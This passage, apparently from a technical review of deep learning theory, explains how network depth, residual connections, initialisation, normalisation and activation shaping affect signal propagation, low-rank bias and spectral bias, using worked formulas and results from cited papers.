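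A calculation by Mingard and colleagues provides a better argument. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the data. The calculation doesn't include an optimiser, yet it predicted fairly well how complex the SGD-trained networks would be, for three targets and several training set sizes. Because it groups functions by complexity, it could miss an optimiser's preference among equally complex functions.

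Optimisers also have biases. In both the single-image experiment and Dragutinović and colleagues' toy task, changing the optimiser changed how the trained network responded to new inputs. The prior over functions doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it can't explain either difference.

Mingard and colleagues claim that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, when most functions that fit the training data would fail on new data. They leave open why one reasonably good network generalises better than another. Whether a 20-layer network will do better than a 5-layer one is usually a question of this second kind, and there is much less evidence that the prior explains such differences.

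## Which design choices keep a deep network sensitive to its input?

Plain ReLU networks with random weights map different inputs to increasingly similar outputs as they get deeper. Residual connections, special initial weights, nearly linear activation functions and normalisation layers can each slow or prevent this, and researchers have used them to train networks with thousands of layers. But some of these remedies help much more with fitting the training data than with generalising to new data.

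### Residual connections

A residual block computes h + αB(h), where h is the incoming representation, B is a small network and α is a scaling factor. Suppose B is random, very wide, ends with a random weight matrix and preserves the magnitude of its input. Take two inputs whose representations have magnitude 1 and cosine similarity c, and let R(c) be the similarity of their block outputs, given by the angle rule for a plain ReLU layer. The random outputs are uncorrelated with h on average, so the cross terms cancel. The new inner product is c + α²R(c) and the new squared magnitude is 1 + α², which gives

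$$c' = \frac{c+\alpha^2R(c)}{1+\alpha^2} = c + \frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}\,\big(R(c)-c\big).$$

A plain layer raises the similarity by R(c) − c. A residual block with α = 1 raises it by half as much. In a network of L blocks with α = 1/√L, each block raises it by only 1/(L + 1) as much. Repeating the rule for two inputs that start at right angles gives these angles:

| Layers or blocks | Plain layers | Residual, α = 1 | Residual, α = 1/√L |
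|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4° | 45.0° | 76.2° |
| 20 | 18.5° | 31.0° | 75.7° |
| 100 | 4.8° | 9.2° | 75.4° |

Unscaled residual connections therefore only delay the merging, because the angle still falls in proportion to 1/depth. With the 1/√L scaling, the angle never drops below about 75.3° at any depth, while a single plain layer reduces it to 71.4°. The scaling also limits how much the representation grows. Each unscaled block doubles the squared magnitude, so the representation is about a thousand times larger after 20 blocks, whereas L scaled blocks together multiply the squared magnitude by at most e ≈ 2.72.

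However, a scaled network starts out behaving like a shallow one. If the blocks were linear, the network's output would be a sum over paths that each pass through some blocks and skip the rest. With 100 scaled blocks, about 37% of the output's squared magnitude would come from the path that skips every block, 37% from paths through exactly one block, 18% from paths through two and only 8% from longer paths. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, cite strong evidence that residual networks behave more like ensembles of shallower networks than like truly deep ones.

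Zhang and colleagues added residual connections to the fully connected networks in their single-image experiment. Each block had two layers and computed x + ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)), without the outer ReLU at the output. Every layer had 784 units, because a block can only add its input to an output of the same size. After training on one image of a 7, these networks had a strong tendency to copy their input, whereas the plain networks had produced noise or the 7. But their outputs on other images became noisier with more layers.

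A residual network tends to copy its input partly because that is what it does when its blocks add nothing, whereas a plain network with zero weights outputs a constant. The noise in the residual network's output probably comes from the blocks' initial random weights. Training on a single image of a 7 corrects what the blocks add to that image, but not necessarily what they add to other images, and a deeper network has more blocks adding to the output. Scaling down what the blocks add should reduce this noise, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

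### Initial weights that preserve every direction

At the boundary between order and chaos, a random layer preserves small differences between inputs on average, but it can stretch some and shrink others. Suppose each layer multiplies squared distances by 1.5 in half of the directions and by 0.5 in the other half. The average factor is 1, but if the directions line up from layer to layer, ten layers multiply some squared distances by about 58 and others by about 0.001. The directions in random layers don't line up perfectly, but the spread between these factors still grows with depth.

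A network has dynamical isometry if it preserves small differences in every direction, meaning that all singular values of its input-output Jacobian are close to 1. This requires orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing lengths or angles, and an activation function with a slope close to 1. Tanh meets the second requirement when its inputs are small, but ReLU doesn't, because its slope is 0 for all negative inputs, even small ones.

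Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended this idea to convolutional networks, which have a further problem. In a wide random CNN, each layer averages the correlations between pixel positions over the filter's window, which keeps whatever is uniform across the image and weakens the rest. In one dimension, with filters three pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every eight pixels keeps (1 + 2 cos 45°)/3 ≈ 80% of its strength per layer, and about 1% after 20 layers. This is the theoretical counterpart of the blurring Zhang and colleagues saw in their untrained 20-layer CNN.

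Xiao and colleagues' solution, Delta-Orthogonal initialisation, puts an orthogonal matrix at the centre of each filter and zeros everywhere else. Each layer therefore starts out copying its input, with the channels rotated. Pixels don't mix with their neighbours, and the image border has no influence, until training changes the other weights.

They used this initialisation to train tanh CNNs of up to 10,000 layers without residual connections or normalisation. The 10,000-layer networks reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. The number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on depth. To save computation, the first few layers shrank the images to 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 pixels, which lowered the accuracy the networks could reach. A 50-layer network without the shrinking reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the best tanh result the researchers could find.

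Making the weights orthogonal helps even when their variance is already correct. A 4,000-layer CNN with Gaussian weights of the correct variance was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after about 60 epochs. With orthogonal weights of the same variance, it passed 60% after one epoch and reached 95% after about seven.

These results don't show what a very deep network would learn from a single image. Zhang and colleagues included ordinary orthogonal initialisation in their single-image tests but did not describe its effect on deep networks separately, and they did not test the Delta-Orthogonal version.

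### Activation functions closer to linear

Another approach is to change the activation function so that each layer distorts similarities less. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (Martens, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) describes a wide random network by its C map, the function that turns the cosine similarity of two inputs into the similarity of their outputs. For 20 plain ReLU layers, the C map squeezes the range from −1 to 1 into about 0.94 to 1. Martens and colleagues call such a map degenerate and argue that it leads to slow training, poor generalisation or both.

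Martens and colleagues control the whole C map through its value at 0 and its slope at 1. The map is convex between 0 and 1, with C(1) = 1. If C(0) = 0, convexity keeps C(c) below c but above the straight line that touches the map at 1. For example, with a slope of 1.5, inputs with a similarity of 0.9 come out with a similarity between 0.85 and 0.9. A slope of exactly 1 forces C(c) = c, which is how a linear network behaves. They also avoid this, because the network's parameters would have to change a lot before it became noticeably nonlinear.

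Deep Kernel Shaping scales and shifts the input and output of each activation function by amounts that depend on the whole network's structure. With it, residual networks without normalisation trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about as fast as standard residual networks. Networks that also lacked residual connections needed a stronger optimiser, such as K-FAC, to match that speed. K-FAC with earlier initialisation methods was not enough, so the shaping also mattered.

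Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, worked out how close to linear a ReLU-like function has to be when depth grows in proportion to width. They give the function one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones:

$$s_\pm = 1 + \frac{c_\pm}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where n is the width and c₊ and c₋ are constants. With c₊ = 0 and c₋ = −1, a network of width 150 has slopes of 1 and 0.92, compared with 1 and 0 for an ordinary ReLU. At width 10,000 the slopes are 1 and 0.99.

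The square root appears for the same reason as in residual blocks. Each layer merges inputs by an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the two slopes. A gap of order 1/√n therefore causes merging of order 1/n per layer, which adds up to a fixed amount over a number of layers proportional to n. Li and colleagues prove that if the gap shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, all inputs merge completely in the limit, and if it shrinks faster, the network behaves like a linear one.

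Shaping doesn't remove the merging caused by limited width, which also affects linear networks. Li and colleagues' equation implies that a random linear network with as many layers as units per layer typically shrinks a small angle between two inputs by about 39%. Their results also apply only to networks before training.

### Normalisation

Batch normalisation centres each unit's values over the batch, which removes what the inputs have in common. It turns the nearly parallel representations from the earlier example, (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), into (0, 0.05) and (0, −0.05), which point in opposite directions. Rescaling then restores the size of the difference. This fits the earlier result about batch normalisation and the loss of independent directions.

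Layer normalisation computes the average and the variance over the units of a layer, separately for each input. Its effect on similarity depends on where it sits. Before the ReLU of a wide random layer, the sums already average to almost zero, so layer normalisation only adjusts their magnitude and the angles shrink as before. After the ReLU, it subtracts the positive average that made the outputs similar. The rule for a plain layer then becomes

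$$c' = \frac{R(c)-1/\pi}{1-1/\pi},$$

where 1/π is the similarity that inputs at right angles would otherwise gain. Batch normalisation before the ReLU gives the same rule if the batch is large and most of its inputs are at right angles to each other.

Under this rule, inputs at right angles stay at right angles. But the rule's slope at c = 1 is about 1.47, so each layer increases the squared distance between nearly identical inputs by about 47%. Twenty layers would increase a very small squared distance about 2,000-fold. Normalisation in a plain ReLU network can therefore replace merging with chaos, which brings exploding gradients.

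Combining normalisation with residual connections avoids both extremes. If each block normalises its input, every block adds an output of the same magnitude. The sum of the earlier outputs keeps growing, so each new block changes it proportionally less. If the starting representation and every block output have magnitude 1, the k-th block acts like a residual block with α² = 1/k. Two inputs that start at right angles are still about 59° apart after 20 blocks and 50° apart after 100. Martens and colleagues similarly interpret residual connections and normalisation as alternative, incomplete ways of controlling the C map.

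### Trainable networks that generalise worse

Xiao and colleagues found that very deep networks can fit their training data but generalise poorly. They trained CNNs with 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10, using orthogonal filters that spread the initial weights evenly over all filter positions. Every network reached 100% training accuracy except the deepest, which they stopped early. Test accuracy fell as depth increased, to about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only slightly better than a fully connected one.

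They suspected that filters with evenly spread initial weights were blurring away spatial detail, so they tested five Gaussian initialisations, ranging from all the variance at the centre of the filter to an even spread over the whole filter. The more even the spread, the faster test accuracy fell with depth. This is good evidence that what a CNN preserves before training can affect how well it generalises afterwards, even if depth doesn't stop it from fitting the training data.

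Although the centred filters preserved everything, test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest that residual connections and batch normalisation may help define a better class of functions, as well as making networks easier to train.

Activation shaping had a similar gap between training and generalisation. Martens and colleagues reported slightly worse generalisation than standard residual networks. Zhang, Botev and Martens wrote that networks trained with Deep Kernel Shaping overfit significantly more than residual networks on ImageNet. They developed a version for leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope for negative inputs. With this version, plain networks achieved validation accuracy competitive with that of residual networks of the same width and depth, and accuracy did not fall with depth. Networks initialised at the boundary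 between order and chaos instead had lower accuracy, which fell with depth.

### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment, and its networks usually have only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. The agent learned without demonstrations or a reward signal. Its critic learned to tell whether a state and action came from the same attempt as a later state. Its actor learned to choose actions that the critic rated as likely to lead to the goal.

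The networks combined residual connections, layer normalisation and Swish, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Removing layer normalisation made performance much worse, and replacing Swish with ReLU greatly reduced the benefit of depth. The scores below are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object (easy) | 308 | 762 |
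| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. Depth also helped more than width in three test environments, where going from 4 to 8 layers at width 256 beat the widest 4-layer networks. In a humanoid maze task, performance was still improving at 256 and 1,024 layers. The humanoid's score in the large maze rose about a thousandfold, but it still spent only 6% of its time near the goal. At 1,024 layers, the actor's loss exploded early in training, so the researchers kept the actor at 512 layers and used the full depth only in the critic. Training took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for 4 layers.

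The deeper critics stayed sensitive to their input. Along one successful run, a 4-layer critic gave states near the goal almost the same representation, while a 64-layer critic spread their representations out. In a maze, the 4-layer critic rated positions by their straight-line distance from the goal, despite a wall in the way, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the route around it. These are visual comparisons of a few examples, but they suggest the opposite of the single-image experiment's result.

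Better exploration accounts for some of the gain. To separate exploration from learning, Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow networks on the same data, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting network was deep, but both did badly when the collecting network was shallow. Depth also helped with unfamiliar goals. After training only on goals up to 3 units away, 4-layer networks could reach a goal 4 units away but no farther, while 64-layer networks sometimes reached the farthest goal, about 6 units away.

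Even with the same architecture, depth did not always help. Methods that learn by predicting future rewards from their own later predictions either gained nothing or got worse beyond four layers. The contrastive method also mostly stopped benefiting from depth when it learned from a fixed dataset instead of collecting its own data. In two of three such tasks, performance dropped sharply between 4 and 64 layers, and in the third it improved slightly. Wang and colleagues tried keeping the actor shallow and starting the critic's last layers with smaller weights, but 4-layer networks still often had the highest success rate.

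## Do deeper networks learn lower-rank functions?

Deep linear networks that start with small weights tend to learn lower-rank matrices than shallow ones, although both can represent the same matrices. The evidence for nonlinear networks is weaker. Deeper ones usually have lower-rank representations, but the main theory about the rank of the functions they learn describes the solution with the smallest weights, which gradient descent may never reach.

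### Why large singular values grow faster

Let W = W_N⋯W₁ be the product of a linear network's weight matrices. Each of its singular values σ links one input direction v to one output direction u. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) worked out how fast each singular value changes during training in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. The main step is easiest to see when each of the N layers multiplies a signal that enters along v by the same factor s, so that σ = s^N.

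Let g be the push on σ, meaning how fast the loss would fall if σ increased. The push on a single layer's s is g s^(N−1), because the other N − 1 layers rescale whatever that layer contributes. With infinitely small training steps, s grows at exactly that rate, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = N s^{N-1}\cdot g\,s^{N-1} = N g\,\sigma^{2-2/N}.$$

Arora and colleagues proved that the same law holds when the directions u and v turn during training.

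At depth 1 the exponent is 0, so a singular value's size doesn't affect how fast it grows. With more layers, small singular values grow more slowly than large ones. The table compares σ = 0.1 with σ = 0.01 when both receive the same constant push, g = 1.

| Depth | Growth rate at 0.1 | Growth rate at 0.01 | Ratio | Smaller value when the larger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
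| 2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.0065 | 21.5 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.0040 | 31.6 | 0.016 |

Most of the effect comes from the first few layers. No matter how deep the network is, the ratio stays below 100 and the value in the last column stays above 0.01.

Depth also amplifies the effect of differences in the push. Suppose two singular values both start at 0.01 and the first receives twice the push of the second. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.51 at depth 1, 0.10 at depth 2 and 0.045 at depth 3. At depth 3, as long as the pushes keep that ratio, the second stays below 0.08 however large the first becomes.

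The law assumes infinitely small steps and balanced initial weights. Weights are balanced when W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for each pair of neighbouring layers, which gives those layers the same singular values and matching directions. Weights close to zero are approximately balanced, since any mismatch between them is tiny.

Small initial weights also matter because training strongly favors larger singular values only when they start small relative to their final size. If two singular values start at 1 and 0.9, their growth rates at depth 3 differ by only 15%, so training favors the larger one just slightly. A classifier trained with cross-entropy can come to behave as if it had started small, because the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, even after every label is correct.

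### Tests on matrix completion

Matrix completion is the task of filling in a matrix from some of its entries, such as predicting film ratings from those that users have already given. Arora and colleagues used random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. A rank-5 matrix of that size has 975 free parameters, so a learner biased toward low rank can recover it from a fraction of its 10,000 entries. Every layer was 100 units wide, so the network could represent a matrix of any rank.

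Networks of depth 3 and 4 recovered missing entries much more accurately than networks of depth 2 when few entries were observed, but all three did well when many were. Depths 3 and 4 were indistinguishable in a closer comparison, which fits the small difference between them in the table. Even smaller initial weights strengthened the low-rank tendency at depth 2, so some of the advantage of depth depends on the initial scale. Arora and colleagues thought a two-layer network might eventually match deeper ones, but only with initial weights far smaller than practitioners use.

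An earlier conjecture held that two-layer networks minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues proved that, in one special case, networks of every depth do this as their initial weights approach zero. But in experiments with few available matrix entries, the networks found solutions with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution. This tendency was stronger in deeper networks.

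A small matrix shows how the two goals can conflict:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Setting the missing entry x to 0 gives a nuclear norm and an effective rank of 2. Setting x to 10 raises the nuclear norm to 10.2 but lowers the effective rank to 1.06. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* cites synthetic examples by Razin and Cohen in which training drives the nuclear norm towards infinity while minimising the rank.

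Depth doesn't always change what a linear network learns. Arora and colleagues cite earlier proofs about fully connected linear classifiers with a single output. Under certain assumptions, gradient descent separates the two classes by the widest possible margin, whatever the number of layers. The product matrix of such a classifier has only one row, so its rank can't exceed 1 whatever its depth.

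### A rank-one reading of the constant output

For one training image x̂, a linear network with tiny initial weights receives a push in only one direction, so at any depth it ends close to the rank-one matrix

$$W = \frac{\hat{x}\hat{x}^\top}{\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}, \qquad f(x) = \frac{\hat{x}^\top x}{\lVert\hat{x}\rVert^2}\,\hat{x}.$$

This matrix returns the training image at varying brightness. If a test image has the same magnitude as the 7 and a correlation of 0.3 with it, the output is a 7 at 30% strength. On the correlation heatmaps, this faint 7 would score 1 against the training image, just as a constant output would. The squared error would distinguish the two, because for the faint 7 it would equal 49% of the 7's mean square.

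One interpretation of the single-image experiment is therefore that deep networks output a 7 because depth favours low rank. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the outputs of linear networks moved towards the 7 as depth increased. But the growth law can't fully explain that finding. When the initial weights are tiny, training doesn't strengthen the other directions at any depth, so even a one-layer network learns the rank-one map.

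Depth may matter here only through the random response left by the initial weights. In a deeper network, that response comes from the product of several random matrices, so it will be weak if each layer shrinks its input. If each layer multiplied the magnitude by 0.6, for example, the response would be 0.6 after one layer and about 0.05 after six. Deeper networks would then produce a cleaner 7 even if depth did not affect how singular values grow. Comparing the singular values of the product matrix before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

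The interpretation fits the deep CNNs less well. They have offsets and ReLUs, so they can output the 7 at full strength for every input. Their squared errors also agreed with the correlations, which suggests that they weren't just returning faint copies.

### Learning one component at a time

The growth law also explains why linear networks with small initial weights learn in stages. If all the weights are zero, each layer's gradient is zero, because it has the other layers' weights as factors. This point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead to lower loss. A network that starts nearby moves very slowly at first, then learns one component quickly and slows down again near another saddle.

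Depth lengthens these pauses. A singular value that starts at one millionth and receives a constant push of 1 takes 1 unit of time to reach 1 at depth 1, 6.9 at depth 2 and 99 at depth 3. A component with half the push takes twice as long, so for about 99 units of time the depth-3 network has learned one component while the other is still negligible, and its matrix is effectively rank one.

Cao, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *A Dynamics Theory of Implicit Regularization in Deep Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, proved a version for training steps of ordinary size. To reconstruct a matrix of rank R, a deep linear network escapes from saddle points in R stages. The final rank is therefore low only if a low-rank matrix fits the data. If the target had full rank and every entry were observed, the network would eventually have to learn all the components.

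Researchers have proved much less about nonlinear networks. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), formal results exist for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data, but saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training remains an open problem, especially for deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) focuses on the first saddle escape and links it to a low-rank bias. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) continues this line of work. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) cites a paper by Zhang, Saxe and Latham that uses saddle-to-saddle dynamics to explain a simplicity bias across architectures.

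Ordinary training does not always follow this pattern. In *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, Huh (2024) found that the rank of a CNN's weight matrices fell and then rose during training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. He suggests this may be because real networks break the assumptions about balanced weights and tiny steps. The optimiser also affects how much the initial scale matters. Das and colleagues found that networks with larger initial weights also ended with larger weights under slow SGD, whereas Adam and Muon brought networks with different initial scales to similar weight norms.

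### The low-rank conjecture

Huh and colleagues conjecture that as depth increases, a larger share of all possible parameter settings gives representations with low effective rank. If so, any reasonable search, not just gradient descent, is likely to end at one of those settings.

Huh and colleagues first drew 4,096 random sets of parameters for networks at each depth from 1 to 16 layers, with 32 units in every layer. For each network, they measured the effective rank of the table of similarities between 256 random inputs. The distribution of effective ranks shifted lower as depth increased, in both linear and ReLU networks. They also proved that, in the limit of infinite width, adding a layer to a random linear network never increases the effective rank of its product matrix.

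In ReLU networks, this result is largely another way of describing how angles between inputs shrink. Two inputs with cosine similarity c give a similarity table with singular values 1 + c and 1 − c. If the inputs start at right angles, their effective rank, measured without the exponential as in Huh and colleagues' work, falls from 0.64 after one wide random layer to 0.12 after 20. As with the angles, later weights can amplify the differences that remain, so low rank here doesn't imply a simple function.

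Training networks on linear regression moved their effective rank towards the true rank of the task, but the deeper ones still had lower effective ranks when the training error reached zero. Networks with 4 or 8 layers did best on held-out data. Deeper networks also had lower-rank representations with tanh, GELU and several other activation functions.

Two further tests addressed possible causes other than depth:

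- **The optimiser.** Huh and colleagues trained linear networks with six methods, including Adam, an evolutionary search, and a random search that kept the best of 100,000 draws. The final effective rank depended on depth in every case, though the random search didn't fit the data perfectly.
- **The starting point.** Huh initialised shallower linear networks so that their product matrices had the same low-rank distribution as a 32-layer network's. The target had rank 24. After training, the shallower networks still had higher-rank representations than the deeper ones.

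These are good reasons to think that depth has an effect beyond gradient descent and initialisation, at least in small linear networks. They don't show that the share of parameter space determines the result. In Dragutinović and colleagues' toy task, two optimisers reached very different ranks with the same architecture, and therefore the same share of parameter space.

Huh and colleagues also trained ReLU networks of up to about 60 layers on linear tasks of rank 1 to 64. Shallow networks fitted them all, but the training error of deep ones rose with both depth and task rank, and none of the many training settings the researchers tried worked. This could be a more dramatic example of the bias, but it could also be a failure of optimisation, because plain deep ReLU networks are hard to train anyway. However, a general failure wouldn't obviously depend on the rank of the task.

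### Adding linear layers to image classifiers

Adding ordinary layers to a classifier changes which functions it can represent. To avoid this, Huh and colleagues replaced each linear part of a network with a product of several linear layers, with no activation functions between them. A twofold expansion uses two linear layers in place of one. The original CNN had four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The accuracies are the best test results reached during training.

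| Network and dataset | Original | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 86.9% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| CNN, CIFAR-100 | 57.0% | 61.2% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 57.3% | 59.1% | | |
| ResNet-10, ImageNet | 62.8% | 63.7% | | |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 67.3% | 67.7% | | |

Huh saw no noticeable improvement from expanding networks that were already deep (ResNet-34 onwards), and in one place he reports that the expanded networks did worse. He takes this as evidence that too many layers create too strong a bias toward low rank.

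The expanded CNN had lower-rank representations, but that may not be why it was more accurate. Adding a penalty on effective rank to the original CNN raised its CIFAR-100 accuracy by only 0.2 points and left its CIFAR-10 accuracy unchanged. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights added 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, and the twofold expansion added 4.2. The extra layers also change the size and direction of each training step, so lower rank could be a side effect of whatever improves the accuracy.

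### Bottleneck rank

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extended the idea of rank from matrices to nonlinear functions. He started from the smallest sum of squared parameters with which a network of L layers can compute a given function. This sum matters when training penalises large weights, and it also describes which functions cross-entropy training favours.

For a linear network with L layers, the weight penalty per layer is the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of the matrix it represents. With two layers, a rank-one matrix with singular value 4 has a penalty of 4 per layer, while a rank-two matrix whose singular values are both 1.5 has a penalty of 3. With four layers, the rank-one matrix has the lower penalty, 2 compared with 2.45, and with 20 layers the penalties are 1.15 and 2.08. As depth grows, the contribution of each nonzero singular value approaches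 1 whatever its size, so the penalty per layer approaches the rank.

The rank of a nonlinear function can be defined in more than one reasonable way. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can change near any single input. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be computed by first reducing the input to k numbers and then computing the output from them. Jacot proved that for very deep, wide, fully connected networks with ReLU-like activations, the minimum squared parameter norm needed to represent a function, divided by the number of layers, lies between the two ranks. The upper bound comes from a network that reduces the input to k numbers in a few layers, copies them through most of its depth, and then computes the output. Each copying layer adds about k to the squared norm.

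*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) finds similar limits for infinitely deep residual networks as a regularisation parameter approaches zero. So residual connections don't necessarily remove the preference for low rank, even though they make copying easy.

Jacot's cost could help explain why deep fully connected networks might not learn to copy in the single-image experiment. Copying 784 independent pixels has a cost of at least 784 per layer. A constant function has rank zero, and storing the picture in the last layer's offsets has a total cost of roughly 784 for an average standardised digit. The two costs are similar at one layer, but at 20 layers the cost of copying is at least 20 times as high. However, Zhang and colleagues used squared error and no weight penalty, so nothing in their training explicitly minimised this cost.

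The calculation doesn't transfer to CNNs, because they share filters across the image. Copying a greyscale image takes only two channels and two weights of size 1 per layer, so twenty layers of copying would need only 40 such weights. Low rank in Jacot's sense is therefore a poor explanation for the CNNs that stopped copying.

### When great depth underestimates the rank

A nonlinear function of rank one can fit any finite dataset with distinct inputs by placing the inputs along a line and then following a curve through their targets. Jacot proved that, in a sufficiently deep network, the solution with the smallest parameter norm has approximately rank one, even if the true function has a higher rank.

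With more data, this solution needs larger weights, because a path through more targets has to be longer and steeper. If the targets fill a square, the length of the shortest path grows roughly as the square root of their number. Suppose 10,000 targets require a slope of 100. The sum of squared weights must then be at least 100^(2/L) per layer, where L is the number of layers. That is 10 with 4 layers but only 1.6 with 20. A rank-two function with moderate slopes needs about 2 per layer. On this rough comparison, the winding path can't have the smaller sum with 13 layers or fewer, and a million targets would raise that limit to 19. Jacot therefore expects networks to recover the true rank over a range of depths that grows with the size of the dataset.

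In his experiments, a 13-layer network trained on 500 examples of a rank-4 function developed middle layers of approximately rank 4. He never saw gradient descent find a solution below the true rank, even in very deep networks. He suggests that it stops at one of many local minima before reaching the global minimum.

Some of the predicted effects appeared in trained networks. In a classification task with four classes on a plane, two-layer networks had points where three classes met, while nine-layer networks had none. Such points would be expected to disappear if a function first places its inputs on a line, because each boundary on a line separates only two classes. Deep autoencoders also moved noisy inputs back towards the training data, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed as a test.

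Gradient descent can also end at a solution whose rank is too high. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, show that linear networks with more than one hidden layer and a weight penalty have local minima of different ranks. Full gradient descent might get stuck at a minimum above the true rank, while SGD always has some probability of jumping to a lower rank. Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network*, found that small batches, high learning rates and strong weight penalties lower the rank of the weight matrices. Researchers comparing networks of different depths can therefore mistake the effect of a change in training settings for an effect of depth, especially if they tune those settings separately for each network.

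## Do deeper networks prefer low-frequency functions?

Neural networks generally learn the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. Adding depth doesn't always strengthen that tendency. Randomly initialized ReLU networks get closer to a constant function as they get deeper, but in several experiments deeper networks learned high frequencies more easily than shallow ones.

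### Frequency of a function and frequency in an image

You can see a function's frequency by gradually blending one image into another and plotting one of the network's outputs, such as an output pixel or a class score. The more often the curve oscillates, the higher the frequency.

Spatial frequency describes variation within one image. Teney and colleagues point out that sharp edges are high frequencies in an image, whereas a target function has high frequencies if similar images often have different labels.

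The single-image experiment looks different under the two meanings. The table uses exact versions of the three behaviours, with the neighbour-subtracting filter as the edge detector.

| Behaviour | Effect on spatial frequencies | One output pixel while the input blends from one image to another |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Keeps them all | Straight line |
| Edge detection | Removes the lowest and strengthens the highest | Straight line |
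| Constant 7 | Always outputs those of the 7 | Flat line |

Neither kind of frequency falls steadily from copying to edge detection to a constant output. Edge detection shifts the balance towards high spatial frequencies, and only the last step lowers the frequency of the function.

### Why low frequencies come first

The neural tangent kernel gives the clearest explanation. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost fixed during training. Let r be the list of errors on the training examples and K the table of kernel similarities between them. With squared error and small steps, gradient descent changes the errors at the rate

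$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\eta K r,$$

where η is the learning rate. Some patterns of error, the eigenvectors of K, keep their shape when multiplied by K and only change in size, by a factor called the eigenvalue. (For a continuous range of inputs, the patterns are called eigenfunctions.) The error along pattern k therefore shrinks independently of the others:

$$a_k(t) = a_k(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_k t}.$$

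Suppose the target is the sum of a slow wave with eigenvalue 1 and a fast wave with eigenvalue 0.01, and the network starts by outputting zero.

| Training time ηt | Error left in the slow wave | Error left in the fast wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 99% |
| 3 | 5% | 97% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 37% |
| 300 | Practically 0% | 5% |

The fast wave takes 100 times as long to reach any given level of error, and bigger training steps can't close the gap. Yang and Salman (2019) analyze training one step at a time in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*. A step of size α multiplies the error along pattern k by 1 − 2αλ_k, and training is stable only if α is below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the example that limit is 1, so each step removes less than 2% of the error in the fast wave.

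This explains spectral bias only if low-frequency patterns have the larger eigenvalues. Yang and Salman prove a version of this for fully connected networks whose inputs are strings of bits, written as +1 and −1. Each eigenfunction is a product of some of the bits, and the number of bits in the product, called its degree, measures its frequency. The constant function has degree 0, a single bit has degree 1, and the parity of n bits has degree n. At every depth, the eigenvalue never increases with degree among the even degrees or among the odd ones. When the number of bits d is large, the eigenvalue for degree k is proportional to 1/dᵏ, so with 128 bits each extra degree typically makes learning around a hundred times slower.

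The majority of three bits a, b and c shows what this means for a classifier. It equals

$$\tfrac12(a+b+c-abc).$$

Gradient descent learns the three single-bit terms at least as fast as the product. A network that has learned only those terms outputs 1.5 when all three bits are +1 and 0.5 when two of them are. The sign is correct for all eight inputs, even though the network is missing a quarter of the function's squared magnitude. A classifier can therefore reach full accuracy before it learns the high-frequency part of its target.

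The kernel calculation applies to very wide networks, but Rahaman and colleagues observed the same order in a ReLU network with 6 layers of 256 units. They trained it to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. After training, small random changes to the weights disrupted the network's fit to the high-frequency waves much more than its fit to the low-frequency ones, which suggests that high frequencies depend on a precise arrangement of weights.

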